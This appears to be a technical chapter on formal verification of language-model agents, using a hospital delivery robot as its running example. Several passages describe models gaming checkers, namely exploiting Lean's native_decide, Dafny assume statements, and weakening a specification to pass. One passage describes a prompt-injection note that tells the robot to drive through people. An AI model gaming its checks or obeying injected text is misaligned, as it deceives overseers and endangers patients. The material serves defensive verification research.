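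A program's author is irrelevant only to the extent that the checker is sound. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts one bad draft in a thousand. If half of the drafts are correct, about 0.1 percent of the accepted ones are wrong. If only one draft in a hundred is correct, about 9 percent of the accepted ones are wrong, because the checker receives 99 bad drafts for every correct one. If no correct program exists, every accepted draft is wrong, and a loop that makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one.

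This calculation treats the checker's mistakes as random. Real mistakes usually come from specific bugs, which a program triggers only if it contains a particular construct. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes one such bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0. A command that searches for a suitable proof step could report success even though the kernel had never verified the theorem. The command `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code, so the user must trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel. Known bugs in that larger body of code have led Lean to accept proofs of "false", a statement from which any other statement follows.

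A human programmer might never encounter such a bug, but a language model trained by rewarding accepted proofs is more likely to, because training reinforces whatever gets accepted. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for passing a checker can teach it to pass without writing correct code. Its remedy is a separate audit of each submitted program, which can overrule the checker.

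Some ways to bypass a checker are official features of the language. In Dafny, an `assume` statement tells the verifier to accept a claim without proof, and a false assumption lets the verifier prove anything. Djinnlang therefore searches the language model's work for `assume` and three similar features before running Dafny. For Lean, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends a separate evaluator that permits only a conservative set of axioms and excludes commands such as `native_decide`. These precautions take little effort, but they cover only known loopholes.

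A checker that is itself a language model offers much weaker protection. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as both author and checker. One copy read an English description of a vehicle's surroundings, including obstacles and a target, and turned it into code for a program that computes safe controllers. The other compared the code with the description and approved it or explained what was wrong.

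Bayat and colleagues tested 60 descriptions of 20 environments. When the language model planned the route directly, 7 of the 60 results were correct. When it only wrote the code for the controller program, 34 were correct, and adding the checker raised this to 39. The checker blocked most of the remaining errors, but a few wrong programs still passed. The researchers limited the loop to two rounds because, in longer loops, the first language model sometimes produced incorrect code that looked valid enough to pass the second.

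A formal checker could not have replaced the second language model here, because the description was in English and there was no formal specification to compare the code with. The controller program can guarantee that the vehicle avoids the obstacles listed in the code, but it cannot detect errors in that list. The second language model helps catch such mistakes, but its approval is not a proof, and Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks formal guarantees.

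### When the checked program is not the one that runs

Even a perfect checker proves nothing about a program it has not examined, which matters when a language model translates a plan into a form that a model checker can read. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on plans written in English in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*. GPT-5 turned each plan into a transition system for the model checker NuSMV and the plan's goal into a temporal-logic property. NuSMV then checked whether the plan reached the goal.

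GPT-5 scored 96.3 percent on F1, a measure that combines the share of accepted plans that are valid with the share of valid plans that are accepted. This score excludes the 6.87 percent of cases in which the process gave no usable answer. If these cases count as failures, the process classified about 89 percent of all the plans correctly. When Ramani and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge the plans directly, without a model checker, it answered every time and scored 99.65 percent on F1.

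The translation therefore introduced more errors than the model checker removed, at least on this benchmark. Ramani and colleagues argue that the formal route is still valuable because a direct judgement carries no formal guarantee. That is true, but the guarantee applies only to the translated transition system. In some cases, GPT-5's translation passed verification although it did not fully reflect the original plan, so NuSMV's result was correct for the translation but did not verify the plan.

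The delivery robot could fail in the same way. Suppose the developers ask a language model to translate the first draft of D1 for another model checker, and the translation includes the condition `~B p`, which the draft lacks. The model checker proves φ1 for the translated rules. The developers then load the original draft, and the robot moves when it receives {p, u}. Checking the Gwendolen program directly with AJPF avoids this problem.

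Developers who check the program directly must also ensure that nobody changes it afterwards. Djinnlang regenerates the Dafny specification immediately before the final check, so a language model cannot pass by editing its copy. It also requires the model's work to include each proof obligation word for word, and only then passes the checked code to the compiler. Henniger and colleagues still have to trust the translator, Dafny and its solver, and the unverified code that connects the program to its surroundings. For the robot, developers could compare a digital fingerprint of the plan library that AJPF checked with a fingerprint of the library on the robot.

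### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation has long had rules about when engineers may use a tool they have not shown to be reliable. DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330 covers tool qualification, which means collecting evidence that a tool can be trusted for a particular purpose. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard prescribes. A code generator therefore does not need qualification if engineers fully verify its output.

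By the same reasoning, a language model that drafts airborne software would not need qualification if engineers verified every draft. It is hard to see how anyone could qualify such a model, because qualification under DO-330 involves stating what a tool should do and testing that it does so, and a language model accepts any request in English.

A proof of φ1 to φ3 would not be enough for the exemption, because it would cover only part of the verification that DO-178C prescribes. That verification includes reviews, tests based on the requirements and measurements of how much of the code the tests exercise. The DO-333 supplement allows formal methods to replace some of the reviews and tests, but engineers have to justify each replacement.

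Trusting a checked program also requires trusting the checker. DO-330 has five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. For the most critical software, a code generator whose output nobody verifies needs TQL-1, because it could introduce an error into that software. A checker can only miss an error, so it normally needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if engineers rely on it to skip other verification steps. In an aircraft, AJPF would therefore need qualification even though the language model would not. A second language model used as the checker would also need qualification, and would be as hard to qualify as the first.

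## When the language model also writes the specification

AJPF can check a language model's plan library against φ1 to φ3 and return a counterexample if the library is faulty. But if the language model also writes φ2 and gets it wrong, AJPF has nothing to check the formula against, because the intended requirement is an English sentence or an idea in a developer's head, which a model checker cannot use. AJPF may then give a valid proof that the robot has a property other than the intended one.

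### Three ways to get φ2 wrong

φ2 requires the robot to call for help eventually whenever it believes that somebody has fallen. Of the robot's 24 decision situations, 12 contain f. The table shows how many of these the correct formula covers, and how many remain covered after each of three errors.

| Error | What AJPF checks | Situations with f covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | □(B f ⇒ ◇help) | 12 |
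| Too weak | □((B f ∧ B u) ⇒ ◇help) | 6 |
| Vacuous | □(B fallen ⇒ ◇help) | 0 |
| Missing | nothing | 0 |

The weak formula requires help only if the delivery is also urgent. In the vacuous formula, the language model wrote `fallen`, but the robot's belief is called `f`. No percept adds `fallen` to the belief base, so the premise is never true and the implication holds in every state. In the last row, the language model formalized the other two requirements but omitted this one.

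R1 to R3 pass the check in all four cases, so a successful proof gives no hint of the error. The harm comes when developers use the same specification to accept different rules. Suppose a language model replaces R3 with these two:

```
R3a  +!deliver : { B f, B u }   <-  call_help;
R3b  +!deliver : { B f, ~B u }  <-  stop;
```

On a routine delivery, this robot stops beside a fallen patient and may never call anybody. It violates the correct φ2, because it never calls for help in a run where the percepts are {f} in every cycle. It satisfies all three faulty specifications, since φ1 and φ3 still hold. If one language model misread the requirement and then wrote both the rules and the formula, the rules would match the formula and the check would succeed.

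Errors that make a specification too strong are easier to notice because AJPF then rejects correct rules and returns a counterexample, as it would for φ3 without its condition.

Language models make these kinds of errors on real requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), several models often wrote an "if-then" in the wrong direction. Reversing φ2 this way would give □(help ⇒ B f), which a robot could satisfy by never calling for help. Another of the paper's requirements allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models often formalized only the rule for the speaker or only the rule for the listeners.

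### How accurately language models translate requirements

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. It reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) have the right meaning. PDDL describes a planning problem by its objects, initial state and goal, and a conventional planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

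Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which paired 145,918 English descriptions with PDDL problems about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Its algorithm turns a generated problem and its reference into graphs and tests whether they match, so different ways of writing the same goal count as correct. A parser could read 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's problems and a planner could solve 94.4 percent, but only 24.8 percent matched the reference. The 34.2 percent came from a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after additional training for the task. The range therefore describes two language models from 2024. A significant share of the errors were simple ones in which the models did not follow the domain they had been given and, for example, declared object types that it did not use.

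Results were still similar in 2025. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on a sample from the same benchmark, and the best got about 32 percent right. Newer models do much better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) measured 79.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a sample of 300 problems. In 58 of these, the English text contradicted the reference, so the highest possible score was 80.7 percent. Sonnet 4.6 solved 239 of the other 242. The choice of model still matters a great deal. Qwen3-Coder 30B scored only 15.2 percent.

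These scores probably overstate how well language models would handle a new application. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium covers only three classical domains and assumes each domain is fixed, so the language model does not have to work out what the actions do. On two benchmarks of constraint problems, Sonnet 4.6's first attempts led to the right answer in only 40.4 and 61.6 percent of cases.

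Temporal logic is closer to what the delivery robot needs. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested two of the strongest current language models. An instruction to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2, for example, should become ◇street_5 ∧ □¬parking_lot_2. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. Each model had one run per benchmark:

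| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a mobile robot | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| 1,992 sentences about five colours, many with nested operators | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

φ3 contains an "always eventually" inside an implication, which makes it more like the second benchmark, where about one translation in four was wrong.

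A program can guarantee that a formula is well formed, but not that its meaning is correct. Schön and colleagues also built a small translator that answers fixed questions about an instruction, such as whether it forbids a place, and a conventional program assembles the answers into a formula. The questions were sufficient to express 674 of the 678 mobile-robot instructions, but the translator got only 80.0 percent right. *LTLGuard* (2026) adds grammar constraints and other symbolic aids to small language models. With all of these aids, the share of valid formulas from Mistral-7B rose from 10.0 to 92.8 percent, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7.1 to 38.5 percent.

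Choosing the right operators is also easier than connecting a formula to the agent's vocabulary. *GinSign* (2025) reports that two earlier systems chose the operators correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases. One of them, Lang2LTL, also tried to match each proposition to the target system, and its accuracy fell to between 38.8 and 73.6 percent, depending on the domain. Writing `fallen` instead of `f` is a matching error.

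Some of the English sentences have no single correct translation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) removed 48.43 percent of its benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Its own system then scored 96.4 and 100 percent on the two most strictly filtered datasets. A hospital's written requirements would not be filtered this way.

### What the safeguards catch

A vacuity check tests whether the premise of an implication can ever be true. For the vacuous version of φ2, developers can use AJPF to prove □¬B fallen. The proof succeeds, so the premise is false in every run. The weak formula passes this check because f and u do occur together. The check also cannot detect missing formulas.

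Mutation means making a small deliberate change and seeing whether the result of the check changes. If developers mutate the weak formula by deleting `B u`, they get the correct, stronger formula φ2. R1 to R3 also satisfy φ2, so the developers have reason to ask why the weak formula includes `B u`.

Developers can also mutate the program by changing the robot's action for one combination of percepts. There are eight combinations and three possible actions, so 16 such changes are possible. The correct φ1 to φ3 rule out 14 of them. The other two make the robot call for help when somebody is in its path but has not fallen. The specification rules out only 11 changes with the weak φ2, and only 8 with a vacuous or missing φ2. Developers can use each surviving change to ask a concrete question, such as whether the robot may stop beside a fallen patient without calling anyone. Mutation can reveal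 a missing requirement, but only one that concerns the robot's existing percepts and actions. For example, it cannot reveal a missing requirement to keep the medicine cold if the robot has no thermometer.

People who cannot read temporal logic can still judge an example. Developers might describe a run in which the robot finds a fallen patient during a routine delivery and then stands still forever. A nurse would reject this run, but the weak formula accepts it, and the disagreement exposes the error. This works only if somebody thinks of the right example. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow in which language-model agents can generate a test suite and proofs that a specification of the program's environment fits the tests. A user can then review the results and point out mistakes. Without that review, the tests could contain the same misreading as the specification.

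Another safeguard is to translate the requirement several times and compare the formulas. An SMT solver searches for a case where one formula is true and another is false. If no such case exists, the two formulas are equivalent. If the solver finds one, developers can use it to decide which formula they meant. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) reports that all such comparisons in its experiments took less than a second. For temporal logic, *NeuroSTAR* uses automata to compare the outputs of several generators, and uses the differences to guide the generators towards a single formula.

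The round-trip method gives each subject area a fixed vocabulary because the comparison requires both formulas to use the same names. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) takes its names from each request, so two faithful translations can use different names. It uses a language model to judge every translation that does not match the reference exactly, so its accuracy figures depend partly on those judgements.

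Agreement between translations is weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem, because repeated attempts by the same language model are not independent. If two translators made independent errors in 10 percent of cases each, both would be wrong only 1 percent of the time. Vaccarino and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 formalize 500 difficult logic problems three times each. About 23 percent of its formalizations gave a wrong answer, but the three attempts disagreed on only 7 problems. Checking a formula by translating it into English and back into logic has a similar weakness. A model could translate the weak φ2 into an accurate English sentence about urgent deliveries, then translate that sentence back into the same weak formula. The two formulas would match, although neither expresses the original requirement.

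Asking a language model to review its own specification can make the specification worse. Across all the benchmarks and models that Vaccarino and colleagues tested, self-review broke 11.8 percent of the initially correct specifications, and it broke more specifications than it repaired. Their alternative, DRAGO, uses fixed rules and additional solver runs to look for specific faults, such as a planning problem that declares fewer objects than the text mentions. It keeps a repair only if the repair reduces the number of faults found, and it broke 1.3 percent of the initially correct specifications. The main kind of fault it misses is an omitted constraint, because the remaining specification still runs normally.

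A person can look for omissions by comparing the requirement with the formula clause by clause, in both directions. In φ2, "whenever" corresponds to □, "somebody has fallen" to `B f`, and "eventually calls for help" to ◇help. The weak version contains `B u`, which nothing in the English sentence supports. This review can catch all three errors if the reviewer also has a list of every requirement and of what each name in the program means, but it cannot find a requirement that nobody wrote down. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) proposes an automated check of clause coverage, partly because language models sometimes leave out part of a statement when formalizing it. *VERAFI* (2025) describes how a language model in Amazon's commercial service Automated Reasoning checks writes each rule both as a formal expression and in ordinary language, so a reviewer can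 read the two side by side.

### Moral duties as solver constraints

With φ2, the developers can at least say which behaviour they want, but moral requirements often don't settle this. A duty to help people in need could require the robot to call a nurse, stay with the patient or abandon the delivery, and reasonable people may disagree about which.

The agent may also lack the concepts needed to express the specification. *NeuroSTAR* formalized driving law, and its main limitation was the gap between the words of the law and the available propositions. The gap is probably wider for moral duties, because none of the delivery robot's percepts indicates whether a patient is distressed or has consented.

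Language models can nevertheless write moral duties as formulas. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, needed dilemmas for training a language model to argue about moral questions, and they wanted to exclude any with an easy compromise. Another model, Gemma-4 31B, took 185 candidates from four classic works of literature. It encoded each as a premise P, which describes the situation, and two duties, D₁ and D₂. The SMT solver Z3 then tested three conditions:

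1. P ∧ D₁ is satisfiable, so the first duty can be fulfilled.
2. P ∧ D₂ is satisfiable, so the second duty can be fulfilled.
3. P ∧ D₁ ∧ D₂ is unsatisfiable, so nothing fulfils both.

Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed. The tests show that the two encoded duties conflict, but not that the encoding captures the duties in the story.

Suppose the delivery robot is carrying urgent medicine when it meets a fallen patient. Let D₁ be "move", D₂ be "help", and P be ¬(move ∧ help), meaning the robot cannot do both at once. All three conditions hold. But if the robot can call a nurse by radio while driving, the dilemma exists only because P is wrong. If the duty is to stay with the patient until a nurse arrives, D₂ covers only the call, and the three conditions still hold. A mistake like this in training data means one poor example, but in a robot's specification it would become the standard that every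 plan has to meet.

A language model may give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, which is a reason not to let it decide whether an encoding is right. In the same study, training made a smaller Gemma model less likely to change its verdict on ambiguous moral questions when the answer options appeared in reverse order. It did so in 6.6 percent of cases, down from 14.3 percent. But its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

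Example runs are probably the most useful safeguard for moral duties, because people can often agree about a particular case without agreeing on a general principle. When they disagree about the case too, someone with the authority to decide, such as a hospital ethics committee, has to do so. The solver can then check whether that decision is consistent with earlier ones.

### Who should write specifications

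The argument for leaving specifications to people is that no later formal check will catch a mistake in them. Djinnlang also leaves them to people. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) argues similarly that, for rules that determine who may use which data, language models should interpret formal results but not be "the source of semantic truth". The models it tested could explain a policy consistently and still fail to reconstruct an equivalent one. Even a small difference can silently give people access they should not have.

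The opposing argument is that too few people can write specifications. Schön and colleagues list the required expertise as one of the two main obstacles to using formal methods, and Dantas and colleagues argue that expert effort cannot scale to all the areas where agents are used. If only experts may write formulas, many agents will probably have no formal specification.

People also make mistakes. Researchers wrote the templates behind Planetarium by hand, and Vaccarino and colleagues later found two defects that made half of its 6,172 floor-tile problems inconsistent with their references. The accuracy figures for language models would be easier to judge if we had figures for engineers translating the same sentences.

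A reasonable compromise is to let a language model draft the formulas and require a person to approve them. The person has to do more than read the formulas, because the weak φ2 looks plausible. Surviving mutations and example runs are more useful because they show specific behaviour to accept or reject, which a nurse may judge better than an expert in temporal logic.

The approved formula must also stay fixed, as it does in Djinnlang. Otherwise, when AJPF rejects R3a and R3b, the language model could add `B u` to φ2 instead of correcting the rules.

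## Why a language model in the deployed loop escapes the model checker

Suppose the developers of the delivery robot delete R1 to R3 and let a language model choose every action. The plan library then needs only one rule, roughly like this:

```
Q1   +!deliver : { }  <-  ask(Reply); do(Reply);
```

In each cycle, the robot sends the language model a prompt with its percepts, the delivery note and any messages from staff, then carries out the reply. AJPF can still examine Q1, but the reply, not Q1, determines whether the robot moves or stops. A neural network computes that reply outside the Gwendolen program, usually on another machine.

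The argument against this kind of runtime use has five premises:

1. A model-checking guarantee covers the deployed agent only if the checker covered every step the agent can take.
2. A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to list its answers.
3. Nobody knows a smaller description of a language model that is faithful to it.
4. A language model can answer the same prompt differently at different times.
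5. Other people can influence the prompts.

If these premises are true, the system that the developers check is not the system that runs.

Premise 1 follows from what a model checker proves. M ⊨ φ means that φ holds on every run of the transition system M, so φ also holds for the robot if every run of the robot is a run of M. If M omits even one of the robot's runs, the guarantee fails, because the robot could hit somebody in that run. AJPF gets M from the program for R1 to R3, but for Q1 it would also need a specification of which replies can follow each prompt.

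### Counting the prompts

The robot with R1 to R3 has 24 decision situations, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tried a trillion of these prompts per second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10³⁰ of them.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states the general result that if a verifier can only send prompts and read the replies, and must never approve a faulty language model, then in the worst case it needs as many queries as there are prompts. Suppose the developers have tried every prompt but one and the robot always behaved correctly. Another language model could give all the same answers and still reply "move" to the last prompt, when a patient is in the path, so the developers cannot tell from the recorded answers which of the two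 models they have.

Most of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts are gibberish that the robot would never send, so the figure exaggerates the practical problem. If the robot only fills three yes-or-no percepts into a fixed template, it can send only eight different prompts. The number becomes unmanageable once people can add free text. A twenty-word note drawn from 2,000 common words allows about 10⁶⁶ combinations. Even if only one in a billion billion made sense, 10⁴⁸ would remain.

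A proof is sometimes possible even when the number of inputs is large. AJPF covers more than a billion sequences of percepts by exploring 25 states, because the program treats many sequences alike. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* makes a similar exception for sets of prompts that a formal rule can describe and a verifier can reduce to a finite abstraction. Premise 2 therefore depends on premise 3, that nobody has such a reduction for the language model itself.

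### Looking for a smaller description

A language model's weights describe it completely, but there are billions of them. Neural-network verifiers try to prove properties directly from the weights. The leading tools take a range of inputs, calculate bounds on what each layer can output, and split the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. Koohestani (2025) points out in *AgentGuard* that this kind of verification is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow.

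The annual competition for these verifiers gives an idea of the sizes involved. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the networks in each benchmark, including these:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | sentence classification | 4,000 |
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision detection | 13,000 |
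| ViT | image classification with transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| VGGNet16 | image classification | 138 million |

VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, was proposed as a challenge, so its size is not evidence that the tools could fully verify a network that large. The ViT networks are more relevant because they are transformers, like language models. Their designers cut them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 50 times the size of VGGNet16 and more than 90,000 times the size of the larger ViT network.

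Researchers are still working on this gap. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tighter bounds than earlier methods, especially in deeper networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies techniques for splitting a large network across several processors. Premise 3 describes the current state of research, and results like these could eventually make it false.

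Besides the difficulty of size, these verifiers mostly prove a different kind of property from φ1. In the ViT benchmark, they try to show that an image keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255. Proving φ1 would require a proof about every prompt that reports a person in the path, however it is worded.

One task in the safeNLP benchmark is to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. A verifier can prove that the small network gives the same answer for every point in a region that contains several wordings of a question. However, the proof does not cover the language model, so a new wording could fall outside the region.

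Developers could instead build the network so that a small change in its input can change its output only by a limited amount. A few tests would then cover all nearby inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such limits suit language models poorly. The limits are based on distances between lists of numbers rather than between texts, they overestimate how much the output can change when a network has many layers, and they prevent the sharp distinctions that some tasks need. For example, the robot should react very differently to "the path is now clear" and "the path is not clear", although only one letter differs.

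Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, argue that a language model also lacks the explicit beliefs and intentions that verifiers of BDI agents rely on. They propose translating the model's statements in a dialogue into logical rules and testing whether these contradict the specification. For example, if the model has asserted that q follows from p and that r follows from q, its statements conflict with a specification that forbids r from following from p. This method can find faults in a recorded conversation, but they acknowledge that an agent that has followed a protocol so far may break it in the next turn.

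A simple stand-in that allows any reply to any prompt is always a faithful description of the language model, but it cannot show that the language model makes good choices.

### Different replies to the same prompt

Even if developers had tested every prompt, they would need the language model to keep giving the same replies. At temperature zero it should, but rounding can change the replies. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

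A server that hosts a language model often processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which its processors add numbers, so the robot's prompt may produce slightly different scores when the server is busy. This usually has no effect, but if "stop" and "move" have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order. In a longer reply, a changed token also becomes part of the input for every later token.

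Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding differences in the much smaller networks of the verification competition made some inputs violate a property on one machine but not on another. They rescored the results with a tolerance of one millionth. Under the new scoring, 19 properties that the tool NNV had reported as true changed from correct results to errors, as did 18 for CORA, 12 for NeuralSAT and 2 for PyRAT. These cases were decided by very small margins in networks that are not language models, so the figures do not indicate how often a robot's replies would change.

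Even a low rate of changed replies would matter over time. If one reply in 10,000 differed from the tested one and the robot sent 1,000 prompts a day, it would have about a 10 percent chance each day of receiving at least one untested reply. An update from the model's supplier could change many replies at once.

Developers can remove most of this variation by running their own copy of the language model with frozen weights, on fixed hardware, and processing one request at a time. Premise 4 is therefore true of many deployments but not of language models in general.

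Above temperature zero, the variation is deliberate and creates a more basic problem for φ1. The standard formula for turning a network's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the sampling procedure discards unlikely tokens, any reply can follow any prompt, including "move" when somebody is in the path. φ1 must hold in every run, so for this robot it is false, not just unproved. Developers could still check how probable a violation is, but that is a different property.

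### Prompts that other people can influence

The robot with R1 to R3 receives only three yes-or-no percepts. An attacker might fool its camera but cannot create a combination of them that AJPF has not explored. The robot with Q1 also reads text. A visitor could stick a note on the parcel saying that the people in the corridor are dummies for a fire drill and that robots should drive through. If the language model follows the note, the robot may move even though its percepts include p.

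Security researchers call this prompt injection. Koohestani lists it among the risks of language-model agents, along with malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another. AgentGuard does not address these attacks or measure how often they succeed, so it supports only the premise that they are possible.

Prompt injection also makes test results less informative, because a low failure rate on ordinary prompts does not imply a low failure rate under attack. Suppose one prompt in a million leads to a dangerous reply. Developers who test 100,000 randomly chosen prompts would have about a 90 percent chance of finding no failure. But an attacker can search for a dangerous prompt, changing the wording until something works.

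### Querying the language model in every reachable state

In a small task, developers can avoid the enormous number of possible prompts by trying only the ones that the agent can actually send. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, did this with five language models of roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They describe the agent's choice of action in state s as

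π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

The function I turns the state into a prompt, f is the language model, and O extracts an action from the model's reply. The agent is memoryless, meaning its choice depends only on the current state.

Their tool starts in the initial state, queries the language model for an action and adds every state to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. The result is a Markov chain, a transition system with a fixed probability for each step. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact probability of an event such as eventually running out of fuel. The language model can be any size, because the tool uses only the actions it outputs.

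In one task, an agent crosses a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid. It moves in the intended direction about a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. With four of the five language models, the probability of falling into the water was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained agent. With the fifth, Mistral 7B, it was 0. That agent satisfies the safety property but can never finish the task, because it can reach only 4 of the 16 squares and a path to the goal passes through at least seven. The numbers match an agent that always tries to go up and slides back and forth along the top row.

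These results disprove the claim that nobody can model-check an agent that uses a language model to choose its actions. For these tasks, premise 2 fails because there are few prompts, and premise 3 doesn't matter because the tool needs no smaller description. However, the method requires identical prompts to produce identical replies, which Gross and colleagues ensured by fixing the random seeds.

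But once the tool has finished, the developers have an action for every reachable state. They can store these actions in a table, like the delivery robot's eight stored answers, and remove the language model without changing the agent's behaviour. If the robot kept calling the language model, each reply would either repeat the stored action or fall outside the proof. Gross and colleagues' method therefore verifies a design-time artifact, even if the deployed agent still queries the language model for each action.

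The method also becomes impractical as the number of states grows. The largest case that finished had 691 states and took 678 seconds, or about one second per state. At that speed, eight prompts would take eight seconds, but if the robot's prompt included the percepts from the last ten cycles, the 8¹⁰ possible versions would take about 34 years. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning are even slower. With DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, the frozen lake's 17 states took more than four hours, and a stock-trading task did not finish within five hours. Faster hardware would help, but it could not offset the growth in the number of prompts once the robot accepts free text.

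### Learning a Markov chain from observed runs

When there are too many prompts to try, developers can estimate an agent's behavior by observing it. Koohestani's AgentGuard records an agent's actions, groups its situations into states that developers define, and estimates the probability of each step from how often it has occurred. Storm then checks the resulting probabilistic model while the agent runs. For an agent that repairs software, for example, AgentGuard might estimate that after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75 percent of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25 percent. Developers can then ask how likely a repair is to succeed, or how many more steps it will probably take.

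Storm's calculation is exact, but it applies to the estimated model. Suppose the robot with Q1 has met a person in its path 300 times and stopped every time. The observed frequency of "move" is zero, so a model checker would prove φ1 for the learned chain. But an agent that moved in 1 percent of such cases would have about a 5 percent chance of stopping all 300 times, so the zero may only mean that the robot has not been observed for long enough. Koohestani acknowledges that this kind of verification cannot prove anything about paths the agent has not yet taken.

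*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding one imaginary observation to every step that the developers consider possible. If all three of the robot's actions are considered possible, the estimated probability of "move" becomes 1/303, or about 0.33 percent. The learned chain can then never satisfy φ1, even if the real robot would always stop. The result now depends on an assumption about steps that did not occur, whereas without the added observations it depends on which steps happened to occur.

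Wang and colleagues also calculate how many observations would make the estimate reliable. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated and true probabilities of staying safe differ by no more than ε:

Pr(|P_estimated − P_true| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the weakest version of this guarantee needs between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs, and a stronger version can need 100,000. The experiments used 30 per scenario, which is too few for even the weakest version. An ε of 0.1 is also large for a hospital, because if the estimated probability of staying safe were 95 percent, the true value could be as low as 85 percent.

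More data would not correct a poor choice of states. Suppose the robot includes its last few replies in each prompt, and the language model always answers "stop" three times and then "move", even if a person is still in the path. If the learned chain has only one state for "person in the path", it assigns "move" a probability of one quarter in every cycle. It then predicts a 68 percent chance of a violation within four cycles, when a violation is actually certain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such errors.

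ProbGuard is still useful as a warning system. It estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o mini:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the language model below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
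| Stop the agent below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warning the language model prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs but moderately reduced the number of completed tasks. Stopping the agent at the same threshold prevented almost all of them, but the agent then completed very few tasks. A hospital might find either option worthwhile. Neither result is evidence for φ1, since some unsafe runs remained in both cases.

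The choice of threshold matters just as much in Wang and colleagues' driving experiments, which used a conventional self-driving system without a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms, but its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds depending on the scenario. At 0.7, the warnings mostly came much earlier, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

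### Unproved and unsafe are different

None of the five premises implies that the robot with Q1 will hurt anyone. It might stop for every person it meets for ten years, and the developers would still have no proof of φ1. They have a proof for the robot with R1 to R3, but that robot can still run into a patient whom its camera misses. If a nurse has sent a message about that patient, the language model might prevent the accident, because it can use information that R1 to R3 do not use.

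Nearly all language-model agents lack a proof, so a missing proof also does little to distinguish dangerous agents from harmless ones. Dantas and colleagues' survey of agent safety found no approach that was at once sound, complete and scalable, preserved the meaning of the requirements, and left the agent useful. Developers have to rely on other evidence, such as tests, operating records or a monitor that blocks forbidden actions.

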